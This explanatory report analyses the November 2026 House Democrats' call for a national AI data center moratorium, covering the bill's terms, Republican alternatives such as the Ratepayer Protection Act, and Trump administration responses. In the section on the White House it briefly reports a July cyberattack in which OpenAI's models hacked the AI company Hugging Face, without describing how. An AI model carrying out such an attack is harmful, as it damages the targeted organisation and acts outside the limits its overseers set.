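# Reactions to the House Democrats' November 2026 call for a national data center moratorium

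## What did the House Democrats call for in November 2026?

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run software. The largest train and run AI models, and some draw more electricity than a city. As technology companies built them across the United States, many nearby residents blamed them for higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and noise. Town councils and state legislatures began to consider moratoriums, or temporary legal bans, on building new data centers. A moratorium lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met.

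On 17 November 2026, a group of House Democrats and members-elect called for a national data center moratorium (the November call). Two weeks earlier, Democrats had won a landslide majority in the House and control of the Senate in the midterm elections. The group urged Congress to pass the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (the Moratorium Act), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Republicans would control both chambers until January, so in practice the group was trying to put the bill on the next Congress's agenda.

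### The press conference

The environmental advocacy group Food & Water Watch hosted the event outside the US Capitol. Two sitting members of the House and two members-elect took part alongside advocates, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts said it was time for Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand a nationwide moratorium. He called for "an immediate change to the status quo" and described President Trump and the White House as "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI." McGovern also accused "big tech oligarchs" of poisoning the water, driving up energy costs and displacing jobs (NewsRadio 560 WHYN, *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers*, 2026).

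Rep. Chellie Pingree of Maine said energy prices were "already sky high in places like Maine" and that data centers were pushing them up further, straining the grid, and polluting air and water. The two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call for a halt to new AI data centers.

McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the floor. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. But they spoke for a group within the party rather than its leadership. Before the November call, NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* described House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and others in the leadership as skeptical of a ban. Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported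 on 1 July that a House committee was about to vote on data center energy legislation with no moratorium under consideration. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat on that committee, had endorsed a national halt a week earlier, according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Formal support for the bill varied even among the speakers. McGovern was an original cosponsor. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed 14 cosponsors at the end of August, and Pingree was not among them. Members-elect cannot cosponsor legislation until they take their seats.

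### What the Moratorium Act would stop

The speakers and the bill's official title both referred to "new data centers," but the operative wording covers much more. That wording appears in both the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442.

A site can count as an "artificial intelligence data center" in either of two ways. One is by use: the site serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale." The other is by hardware. Here the site must have a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it must also have either racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts or a cooling system that brings liquid to the components. (A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. Twenty megawatts would feed a thousand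 racks at 20 kilowatts each.)

The definition covers some buildings that have nothing to do with AI, because meeting either test is enough. A 25-megawatt cloud facility with liquid cooling would fall under the ban even if it never ran an AI model, as would a cryptocurrency mine of that size with its machines submerged in coolant. A 25-megawatt site with air cooling and ordinary racks would not be covered unless someone used it for AI at scale. The bill does not define "at scale," and the test by use has no minimum size, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a five-megawatt building used to answer chatbot queries.

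The definition also treats connected sites under common ownership or control as a single data center, so a developer could not get under 20 megawatts by dividing a campus among subsidiaries.

From the day of enactment, "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means that builders would have to stop work on half-finished projects as well as planned ones, and "upgrading" extends the ban to sites already in operation. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, but it lists server racks among the parts of a data center, so replacing old racks with more powerful ones might well count. Existing centers could keep running with the equipment they have.

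The summaries describe a milder moratorium than the bill does. The sponsors' plain-language guide, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a halt on "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects," which leaves out existing sites. Ocasio-Cortez's press release mentioned the expansion of existing centers, but not work already under way.

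The bill contains no exemptions, including for hospitals or the military, and no fines or criminal penalties. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, send companies written questions, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill has no provision for stopping a builder who already holds every necessary permit, so the government would presumably have to ask a court to do so.

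The Secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its water and energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages, number of permanent and temporary jobs, and any agreements with utilities or governments over land and power. Residents in many places have complained that local officials kept such agreements secret, and the reports would address that complaint whether or not construction stopped.

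### What would end the halt

The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws meeting a list of conditions and one of those laws explicitly ended it.

Under the first condition, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity." This standard resembles the one that American regulators apply to new medicines. Under the second, the laws would have to ensure that workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies to prevent job displacement and some way of sharing AI companies' wealth with the public.

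Only then does the list turn to data centers. Any center that a company builds or upgrades after the halt would have to meet five requirements:

- It does not raise consumers' utility bills.
- It does not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities it affects have the power to approve or reject it.
- It receives no government subsidy.
- It creates union jobs, with prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships.

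Even a law that dealt completely with electricity bills and water would not meet the Moratorium Act's terms. Congress would also have to set up a licensing system for AI products and settle what to do about automation, and it has done neither. The Act uses construction as leverage to get AI as a whole regulated, whereas Pingree's case on 17 November was about bills, the grid and pollution, which Congress could in principle address with rules on data centers alone.

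Only Congress could lift the moratorium, not a president or agency acting alone. But the conditions for lifting it would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary statute that met none of them, provided the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto. The conditions are in effect a statement of what the sponsors want in exchange for letting construction resume.

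The bill's remaining section, on exports, would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the sale of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale elsewhere, to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones on the list. The ban would start on the date of enactment. It would cover all semiconductors and any product containing them, including computers, networking equipment and storage, if the buyer intends one of those AI uses. That is broader than the "advanced AI chips" described in the sponsors' guide. The bill would also stop companies from re-exporting such hardware between foreign countries or transferring it to a new user within one.

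No other country seems to have comparable laws, and the United States would also lack them when the ban began, since their absence is the reason for the construction halt. The export ban would apply to American allies as well as rivals until they passed laws on product approval, automation, local consent and union labor. It has no termination clause, so it would continue after construction resumed in the United States.

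### Where the bill came from

Sanders introduced the Senate version on 25 March 2026 and announced it with Ocasio-Cortez the same day. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee.

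The bill opens with sixteen findings, fifteen of which concern AI and its makers in general. Most are warnings from people who build or finance the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. The remaining finding describes a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

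Some of these quotations support the bill less well than others. Sanders cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as leaders who favor a slowdown. But both men said other countries would have to slow down too, a condition the findings include. The Moratorium Act would start the American halt at once, whatever other countries did, and rely on the export ban to get them to follow.

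When she introduced the House version, Ocasio-Cortez emphasized present harms more than catastrophe. Her office's statement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), mentions surveillance by immigration authorities, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electric bills, and attributes them all to the lack of federal AI law. She told NOTUS that voters wanted "actual consent in these communities on what is built," whether through a moratorium or a pause.

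Calls for a national halt predate the bill. Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025 and was the first national organization to do so, according to its own *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026). On 8 December 2025 it sent Congress a letter signed by more than 230 groups, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth. Another letter followed on 11 June 2026, this time with more than 520 organizations, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In December the groups opposed all new data centers, including those serving cryptocurrency, but by June they had narrowed their target to "hyperscale" ones, the very large centers of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

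On 5 November, after the election, the group's press contact, Seth Gladstone (2026), announced in *160+ Groups to Congress* that more than 160 groups were asking Congress to reject looser permitting rules and keep AI data centers off public lands. A fundraising banner on the same page read, "The Blue Wave opened Congress' doors." The press conference took place twelve days later.

### Why the demand arose

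The December letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), uses figures to make the environmental case. The groups wrote that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million households. Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of the power that data centers use. Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent between 2021 and 2024, which the groups attributed "largely" to data centers.

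The household comparisons are projections that hold only if the tripling happens. The group's later form letter to members of Congress, on Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress*, omits this condition and says that energy demand for data centers "is expected to triple by 2028." The rise in electricity rates is a measurement, but the letter gives no evidence of how much of the rise data centers account for.

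Noise and secrecy come up more often in local disputes than in national letters. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported on 13 November that noise near some centers had become unbearable, and that residents wanted to hold companies to their promises of jobs. The AI models running in the centers may also replace workers elsewhere. At the March announcement, Ocasio-Cortez blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, according to the news report *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

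That report also cites a March 2026 poll in which most Americans were skeptical of technology companies' pledges to cover the rate increases that their data centers cause. The finding partly helps the bill's sponsors, because it shows that voluntary promises had not reassured the public. But the poll measured trust in companies, and people who distrust a pledge may want a binding rule on costs without wanting a moratorium.

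The actions of local and state governments are better evidence of support for an actual halt. Ocasio-Cortez said that more than 100 communities in 12 states had enacted their own moratoriums by the spring (The Washington Times, 1 April 2026). Maine's legislature voted to bar permits for data centers until November 2027. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the governor vetoed the measure because it made no exception for one project with strong local backing. Lawmakers in more than half a dozen states have considered similar bills.

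New York went furthest when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year halt on new large data centers in July 2026 (the New York pause). The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to use the time to identify possible rules and policies for how data centers operate. The New York pause is much more modest than the Moratorium Act because it ends after a year, while the federal halt would last until Congress agreed on AI legislation. Even so, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* on 15 July that supporters of the industry feared it would encourage Democrats elsewhere to impose restrictions.

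By late summer, data centers had become an issue for both parties in the midterm campaign. On 20 August, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Michigan's open Senate seat, endorsed a "pause" on data center construction while running against a progressive Democrat (Cama, 2026, *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*). Data centers had also become a contested issue in Ohio's Senate race. In California, the Democrat challenging Rep. David Valadao backed a one-year pause within the district. After the Republican losses, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged fellow Republicans to act on data centers before they lost their majority, and he included a moratorium among his proposals.

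Campaigners read the election result as an instruction to Congress. *Tell the Incoming Congress*, a petition from the advocacy group Free Press Action, says "The people have spoken" and asks new members to make a federal moratorium a priority. It says voters in red and blue states alike found common ground in opposing data centers, but cites no exit poll or other survey. The Times Republican report calls data centers a major issue in the elections, and the candidates plainly thought so too. But a vote for a Democrat could express anger about prices in general, and Jason Williamson, who runs an AI startup and teaches at the University of Virginia, told Newsweek that these midterms, like every election, were about the economy. Because candidates of both parties promised some kind of pause, the party totals are a poor guide to how many voters wanted one, and an even poorer guide to how many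 wanted it to last until Congress had regulated AI.

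## How did Republicans in Congress answer?

The clearest Republican answer came from Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 18 November, a day after the call, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that he "remains firmly opposed" to a pause on data center development. The Moratorium Act is before his committee, and he decides which bills get a hearing, so the bill has almost no way to advance without his support until Democrats take over in January.

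Guthrie had given his reasons on 12 May, when he criticized proposals to pause or limit data centers over their power use and asked Congress to pass permitting reform by the end of the summer instead, according to *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (Mackie, 2026). The package would speed up power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. "We want to reform the process, not the standard," Guthrie said, meaning that existing environmental rules would stay. The aim is to relieve a strained grid by expanding it rather than by turning away data centers, its largest new customers. Food & Water Watch and its allies oppose looser permitting rules.

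Guthrie gave a second reason in a June interview for *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026). He said it was fair for people to be concerned, but that refusing to build anything "can take our communities out of what could be the industry of the future."

Several of those communities had already paused or rejected data centers. Breckinridge and Daviess counties, both in Guthrie's heavily Republican district, had passed one-year moratoriums. Meade County had voted down a proposed data center after 3,000 people signed a petition against it. Hancock County was going ahead with a project worth up to $14 billion on the site of a former aluminum smelter, though some residents were petitioning to pause it. The developer, the Bitcoin mining company TeraWulf, hoped to open it as early as 2027.

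The four counties show both the strength and the weakness of Guthrie's argument. A county moratorium leaves the neighbors free to choose differently, whereas the Moratorium Act would stop work in Hancock County whatever its officials wanted, which is a real drawback of a national ban. But the fear of missing out on an industry applies less to a national halt than to a local one, because a county that refuses a project alone may lose it to the next county, and a national halt would bind every American county equally. The remaining worry is that the industry would go abroad, which Guthrie and other Republicans usually express as a worry about China.

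Guthrie also suspected that China was behind some of the opposition. In early June he and two subcommittee chairmen, Bob Latta of Ohio and John Joyce of Pennsylvania, asked White House advisers and the FBI to investigate. "Americans deserve to know who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign," Guthrie said. The request is not evidence of foreign money, and the opposition in his own district appears to be local. Maranda McDaniel, a constituent who started a petition in Daviess County, told Davidson and Portuondo that she was surprised by how quickly it took off.

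### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The main thing Guthrie offered in place of a halt was the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on who pays for the electrical equipment that data centers need. (Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices.)

Guthrie gradually came to support a federal law. In March the White House urged Congress to write its voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law, and Guthrie joined Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise in saying that Congress "must take action." A week later he was unsure that a federal law was necessary and said that perhaps "each local community can do it themselves" (Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*, 27 March). On 10 June he told a Politico conference that he wanted to put the pledge "into statute" (Quiñones (2026), in *Guthrie doubles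 down on data center energy legislation*). Eight days later Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the bill with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat.

The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. Under that law, Congress writes model standards for electricity regulation, and state regulators must consider each one but can turn it down. According to the bill tracker PRIA, the new standard would apply to non-residential sites that mainly run computers and store data, and that have a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. It would require utilities to charge these customers the full extra cost of any power plant, transmission line or local grid upgrade needed to serve them. A customer would have to provide money or a financial guarantee before work began. If it later canceled its contract or stopped buying power, it would still owe any unpaid costs, and the utility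 could not pass them on to other customers.

State regulators would have a year to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. The deadlines would not apply to states that had already adopted or considered a comparable standard, or whose legislatures had voted on one. A state whose legislature had rejected a similar standard would therefore not have to consider this one.

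State commissions would have to "consider a strategy" for making data centers pay their own way, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's press release, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). A commission could hold its hearing, decide that its existing rates were fair and change nothing. Short descriptions often make the bill sound stronger than this. PRIA's summary describes a standard that "forces" utilities to recover the costs, and Merino (2026), in *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*, described a measure "aimed at requiring data centers to cover the energy costs."

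Still, a duty to consider would give consumer advocates in many states a formal proceeding, a deadline and a ready-made rule to argue for. The data center industry also thought the bill worth opposing. Earlier drafts covered large electricity users in general, but in July the committee narrowed the bill to data centers. Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that these late changes turned the industry's lobbyists against it. The narrower standard would cover a large enough data center on the old smelter site in Hancock County, but not a reopened smelter drawing the same amount of power.

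### How the bill got stuck

The committee approved the bill 52–0 on 21 July. Davidson (2026), in *House committee approves data center energy bill*, called it the first major bipartisan effort in Congress to deal with the energy effects of data centers. There was a good deal of dissatisfaction despite the unanimous vote. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), had endorsed a national halt in June. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) noted at the time, in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, that this put him at odds with Guthrie. According to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, Pallone said at the committee's July session that the bills before it were "a good start" but did not "go far enough" to make technology companies pay for the demand they create.

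House Republican leaders then hesitated. In early September an aide said that leadership had "heard concerns from members," according to Roll Call's *GOP consensus elusive on timing, scope of data centers bill* (2026). Critics commonly complained that the bill singled out data centers, would slow American AI development, was unnecessary given companies' voluntary commitments, and imposed a single federal standard on decisions best left to local communities. The complaint about a federal standard is weak, because the bill lets each state reject it. The complaint about singling out data centers is fairer, because a new transmission line costs the same whether it serves a data center or a steel mill. The bill's supporters would need some other reason for treating the two differently, such as how quickly data centers are arriving.

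The approaching election seems to have changed the leaders' minds. PRIA has 42 cosponsors, 35 of them Republicans, and more than half of the 42 signed on between 27 August and 10 September. One of the last was David Valadao of California, whose challenger wanted a local pause. Speaking frankly about the political value of a vote, Guthrie told reporters on 2 September that members needed to be able to go home and say "I've addressed your concern, at least from the House perspective."

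Two weeks later, on 16 September, the House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3, using a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

In the Senate, however, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sought quick passage the next day and failed, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On 30 September, senators voted 57 to 43 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed (Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026)), so the Senate never voted on its contents.

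Senate Democrats blocked the House-passed bill because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. They also dismissed it as political messaging (National Journal, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026). Guthrie's remark about what members could say at home partly supports that charge. But nearly every House Democrat who voted had supported the same bill two weeks earlier, and Senate Democrats also had an election coming. Blocking the bill denied Republicans an achievement to campaign on and left federal law on these costs unchanged. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January.

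### What the Republican bills leave out

The Ratepayer Protection Act addresses only part of one complaint behind the November call, the one about electricity bills. It also reaches fewer sites than the Moratorium Act. Its threshold is 100 megawatts, compared with 20 in the Moratorium Act's hardware test, so a 60-megawatt data center could fall under the moratorium but not under the cost standard. The standard concerns the equipment needed to serve a particular customer, so it would not compensate other ratepayers if many new data centers together pushed up the market price of power.

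Guthrie's committee also considered a separate proposal on water. On 3 September its environment subcommittee held a hearing on draft legislation that would bar states from letting public water systems recover data center costs from anyone except the data center's owner and operator. This is stricter than the electricity bill, which only asks states to consider acting. But it was only a discussion draft, and it too deals with who pays. A company willing to pay could still draw as much water as the local system would sell it, so the draft would do little for a town worried about running short.

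Some Republicans doubted that water was much of a problem. At the hearing, August Pfluger of Texas asked witnesses for evidence that people had overstated how much water data centers use (Davidson, 2026, *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*). Pfluger suggested that water use was "highly project and location specific," and a witness from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed. That is probably right, but it also means that a low national average does not help places where a data center draws on a scarce supply.

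Neither bill deals with noise or gives residents a say over where data centers go, although several members at the hearing stressed the importance of local decisions on siting. Local governments would keep their existing powers, including the power to pass their own moratoriums.

Another Republican bill would have made it harder to stop a project. The Protect American AI Act, which Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced in March, would have kept permits for AI data centers in force while opponents challenged the environmental reviews in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). Residents could have won their lawsuit after the data center was already built. The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote for 26 March but called it off at the last minute. Baumgartner blamed logistics. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky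 Republican on the committee, had announced he would vote no because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law," and said he was not the only Republican uncomfortable with the bill.

These bills don't address AI itself. They require no safety review before release and set no policy on automation or job losses. A Republican could reasonably reply that those questions belong in separate legislation, and that delaying data centers is a clumsy way to settle them. But in March the president had asked Congress to override state AI laws while acting on data centers, so voters who feared AI had little reason to expect the separate legislation to be strict.

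### The split within the party

Massie objected from the party's small-government side, arguing that if the rules were too onerous, Congress should repeal them for everyone. Speaker Johnson, by contrast, wanted to build faster. In a speech on 25 March, he called for more gas, oil, nuclear and coal power for data centers and less "red tape."

By late summer, the more urgent division was between members with safe seats and those without. On 31 August, Trump wrote that communities that did not want data centers would end up "backwards and poor." Rob Bresnahan, who was defending a competitive seat in Pennsylvania, responded in an interview for *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms* (Davidson and Brugger, 2026), "My communities know what they want to live next to." Data centers had come up at a meeting Johnson held with first-term members on the day of Trump's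 post, and Bresnahan said people at home were "begging us for help."

Some Republicans broke with the president's tone without backing a halt. Bresnahan wanted Congress to act, which in September meant bills on costs. Evans, whose race was a toss-up, told the September hearing that the country needed the infrastructure to beat "communist China" but that communities also had to know companies were building it responsibly. This position became common among vulnerable Republicans because it let them side with worried residents without opposing the industry or the president, though it left vague what "responsibly" would require.

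Dan Crenshaw of Texas scorned politicians who went further, saying at the same hearing that some lawmakers preferred to "mirror" voters' anger back to them to get their votes.

A few Republicans went further. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Senate candidate, had endorsed a pause in August, eleven days before Trump's post. But Rogers was seeking a moratorium in Michigan, and a politician can support a state's right to stop building while opposing a federal ban.

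Senator Hawley is the more important case. In March he was promoting a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would force data centers to find independent sources of power. He and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also pressed the administration to require annual reports on how much energy data centers use, a milder requirement than the quarterly reporting in the Moratorium Act. By mid-November he had proposed a moratorium.

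### After the Republican losses

The midterms gave Republicans fresh evidence of how unpopular data centers had become. By the day after the election, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and had favored tighter controls in 46 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Places with strong opposition are the most likely to hold such votes, so the count overstates national opposition. A vote for local limits also doesn't imply support for a federal halt. But the resistance extended to Republican areas. On 9 November the city council of Edmond, in heavily Republican Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

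Guthrie did not adopt Hawley's view after the losses. Earlier that year he had gone from doubting that a federal law was needed to pushing one through the House, but on 18 November he was no more willing to accept a pause than he had been in May.

In January a Democrat will take over Guthrie's committee. By custom it would be Pallone, who supports a national halt. Republicans who want to revive the Ratepayer Protection Act would then need his agreement, and he thought the bill too weak the first time.

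## How did the White House answer, and would a halt help China?

No reply to the November call has turned up from President Trump, the White House press office, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or Interior Secretary Doug Burgum. Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026) quotes ProPublica reporting that Burgum leads the White House's AI push and has large investments in AI companies. An official may have answered somewhere that drew little notice. But the administration's views were already known, because Trump had spent much of the summer and fall defending data centers.

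The administration did act on data centers that week, though not in response to the House Democrats. By the morning of the press conference, it had issued a new rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

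On 18 November, people briefed on the matter said the administration would also press ahead with a plan to block imports of Chinese data center equipment. Amazon, Google and Meta had lobbied against the plan, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The plan dates back to at least August, when the Federal Communications Commission was seeking to ban new models of Chinese optical transceivers, which let servers exchange data over fiber-optic cable. So the White House was willing to inconvenience the companies building data centers when it saw a security reason, but it had shown no such willingness toward a halt.

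### The New York pause

The administration's position developed over several months before the call, and in early summer it was conciliatory. Energy Secretary Wright told a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business that "there's nothing wrong" with people who criticize data centers, and that the aim was to win their "hearts and minds" (Combs (2026), in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*, 1 July).

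Trump was much harsher two weeks later, after Governor Hochul ordered the New York pause. He accused her of acting for political reasons, as Combs (2026) reported in *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* on 15 July. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) quoted his post at length, including his claim that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in New York. Hochul had in fact ordered a one-year halt on new large data centers.

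Trump predicted that the jobs and tax revenue, which he called "LIQUID GOLD," would go to other states, mostly Republican ones. He ended the post by warning that Democrats must not cause the country to lose data centers and AI to China. His prediction weakens that warning, because a project that leaves New York for Alabama is still in the United States. New York's loss would do little to help China unless many other states followed its example or ran out of room and power. A national halt would prevent projects from moving to another state, so the warning about China is a better argument against the November call than against the state policy that prompted it.

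### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In the same July post, Trump wrote that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power." The administration pursued this mainly through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off household bills. Trump had persuaded several large technology companies to sign it, according to Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic in midterm races*. On 23 July, Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had signed as well (Rowe (2026), in *WATCH LIVE*).

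Regulators cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary pledge, though it may face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The governors' signatures could matter more than the companies', since in most states the governor appoints the regulators who set electricity prices. But those regulators have to follow state law and the evidence in each case, which a governor's promise to the president doesn't change. More than half of the governors were also not on the July list.

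The White House had in effect acknowledged the problem in March, when it asked Congress to write the pledge into law. Congress had not done so when the House Democrats called for the moratorium, so the federal government's answer on electricity bills still depended on promises. The pledge also covers only electricity and infrastructure costs, not noise or whether residents want a data center at all.

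### From "backwards and poor" to a dividend

In August, with the midterms approaching, Trump began promoting data centers to the public, saying the industry needed "a little public relations help." Speaking beside cryptocurrency leaders at the White House, he said that a mayor or governor offered a data center should "absolutely want it" because the jobs and taxes were "enormous." Bedayn and colleagues noted that nobody in a competitive race was using that message. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had just warned AI companies that anger over data centers could lead the party to lose Jon Husted's Senate seat in Ohio. Husted later lost it to the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

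Trump also criticized a Republican governor, Greg Abbott of Texas, for pausing new data center projects. In an August interview with the news outlet Punchbowl, Trump called the pause "a mistake" but added, "I'm not taking positions." He said data centers could be "bigger than oil."

Trump's post about communities ending up "backwards and poor" followed on 31 August. ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) quoted the rest, in which Trump promised communities that accepted data centers "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place." He then wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement."

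A town that accepts a data center may well collect a lot of tax, but that depends on the deal, and a town that turns down a bad one may be no poorer. Bedayn and colleagues pointed out that states competing for these projects often give lucrative tax breaks. The sites also employ few people in the long run for their size, because many of the jobs are in construction and end when the site is built.

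Vice President JD Vance, asked about the post the same day, gave a milder version of it. Vance guessed that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where data centers raised utility bills, and said companies should build power plants along with their data centers and put electricity back into the grid. This answer at least acknowledged that opponents had a real complaint. But residents also worry about their wells, noise, dirty air and the character of their towns, so 99 percent is surely too high. A gas plant next to a data center might lower the neighbors' bills but make the noise and air worse.

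Two weeks later, on 14 September, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Most of his posts that day were about AI itself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower AI development in an essay, citing AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

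The claim of a conspiracy is weak. Vance had already offered an ordinary explanation for the opposition, and voters in Republican counties had reached similar views without any obvious help from abroad. China might welcome a halt in American construction, but that doesn't mean it organized the people asking for one. Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it could equally be a reason to listen to them, since people seldom invent warnings that would cost them money.

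Still, the September posts bear most directly on the November call. The Moratorium Act would keep construction stopped until the government reviewed AI products before their release, and Trump had just dismissed the need for guardrails of that kind. Yet he also boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He seemed to prefer intervening case by case to working under a general law. McGovern's phrase "asleep at the switch" is not very accurate, because Trump had heard the case for regulating AI and rejected it.

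Trump's tone changed on 21 October, thirteen days before the election. In another post, he said that new and large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and should give or sell any surplus to the local community or the grid. He also suggested that developers pay a "dividend" to communities, individual residents or both. The aim was to reduce local opposition, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026).

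Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* described this as Trump finally joining other Republicans, who had been looking for a position they could campaign on. That is true on electricity but less so on local consent. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said in September that companies shouldn't go to places without local support, whereas Trump proposed paying communities to change their minds, without giving them a right to refuse.

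The mandate also had no legal force, because a president cannot require a company to build a power plant through a post. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) noted that Trump gave no amount, eligibility rules, funding method or timetable for the dividend. He said that such deals had already changed local opinion but gave no example.

If the government did enforce such a rule, it would probably slow construction, because power plants take time to build and a large data center would have to wait if its owner's plant wasn't finished. The delay would vary by site and end when the power was ready, so the rule would be far milder than the Moratorium Act. Still, Trump too had proposed a condition that some projects could not meet right away.

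This change came before the midterms. No statement by Trump on data centers since the vote has turned up, so it's unclear whether the losses moved him any further. Newspapers disagreed about what voters had wanted. In excerpts published on 17 November in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a Guardian editorial called the president "deaf to voter frustration," while The Washington Post argued that voters had not rejected data centers and were "demanding better terms." If the Post is right, the October offer was closer to what voters wanted than the August insult, though many of the local measures the Post had in mind were temporary moratoriums.

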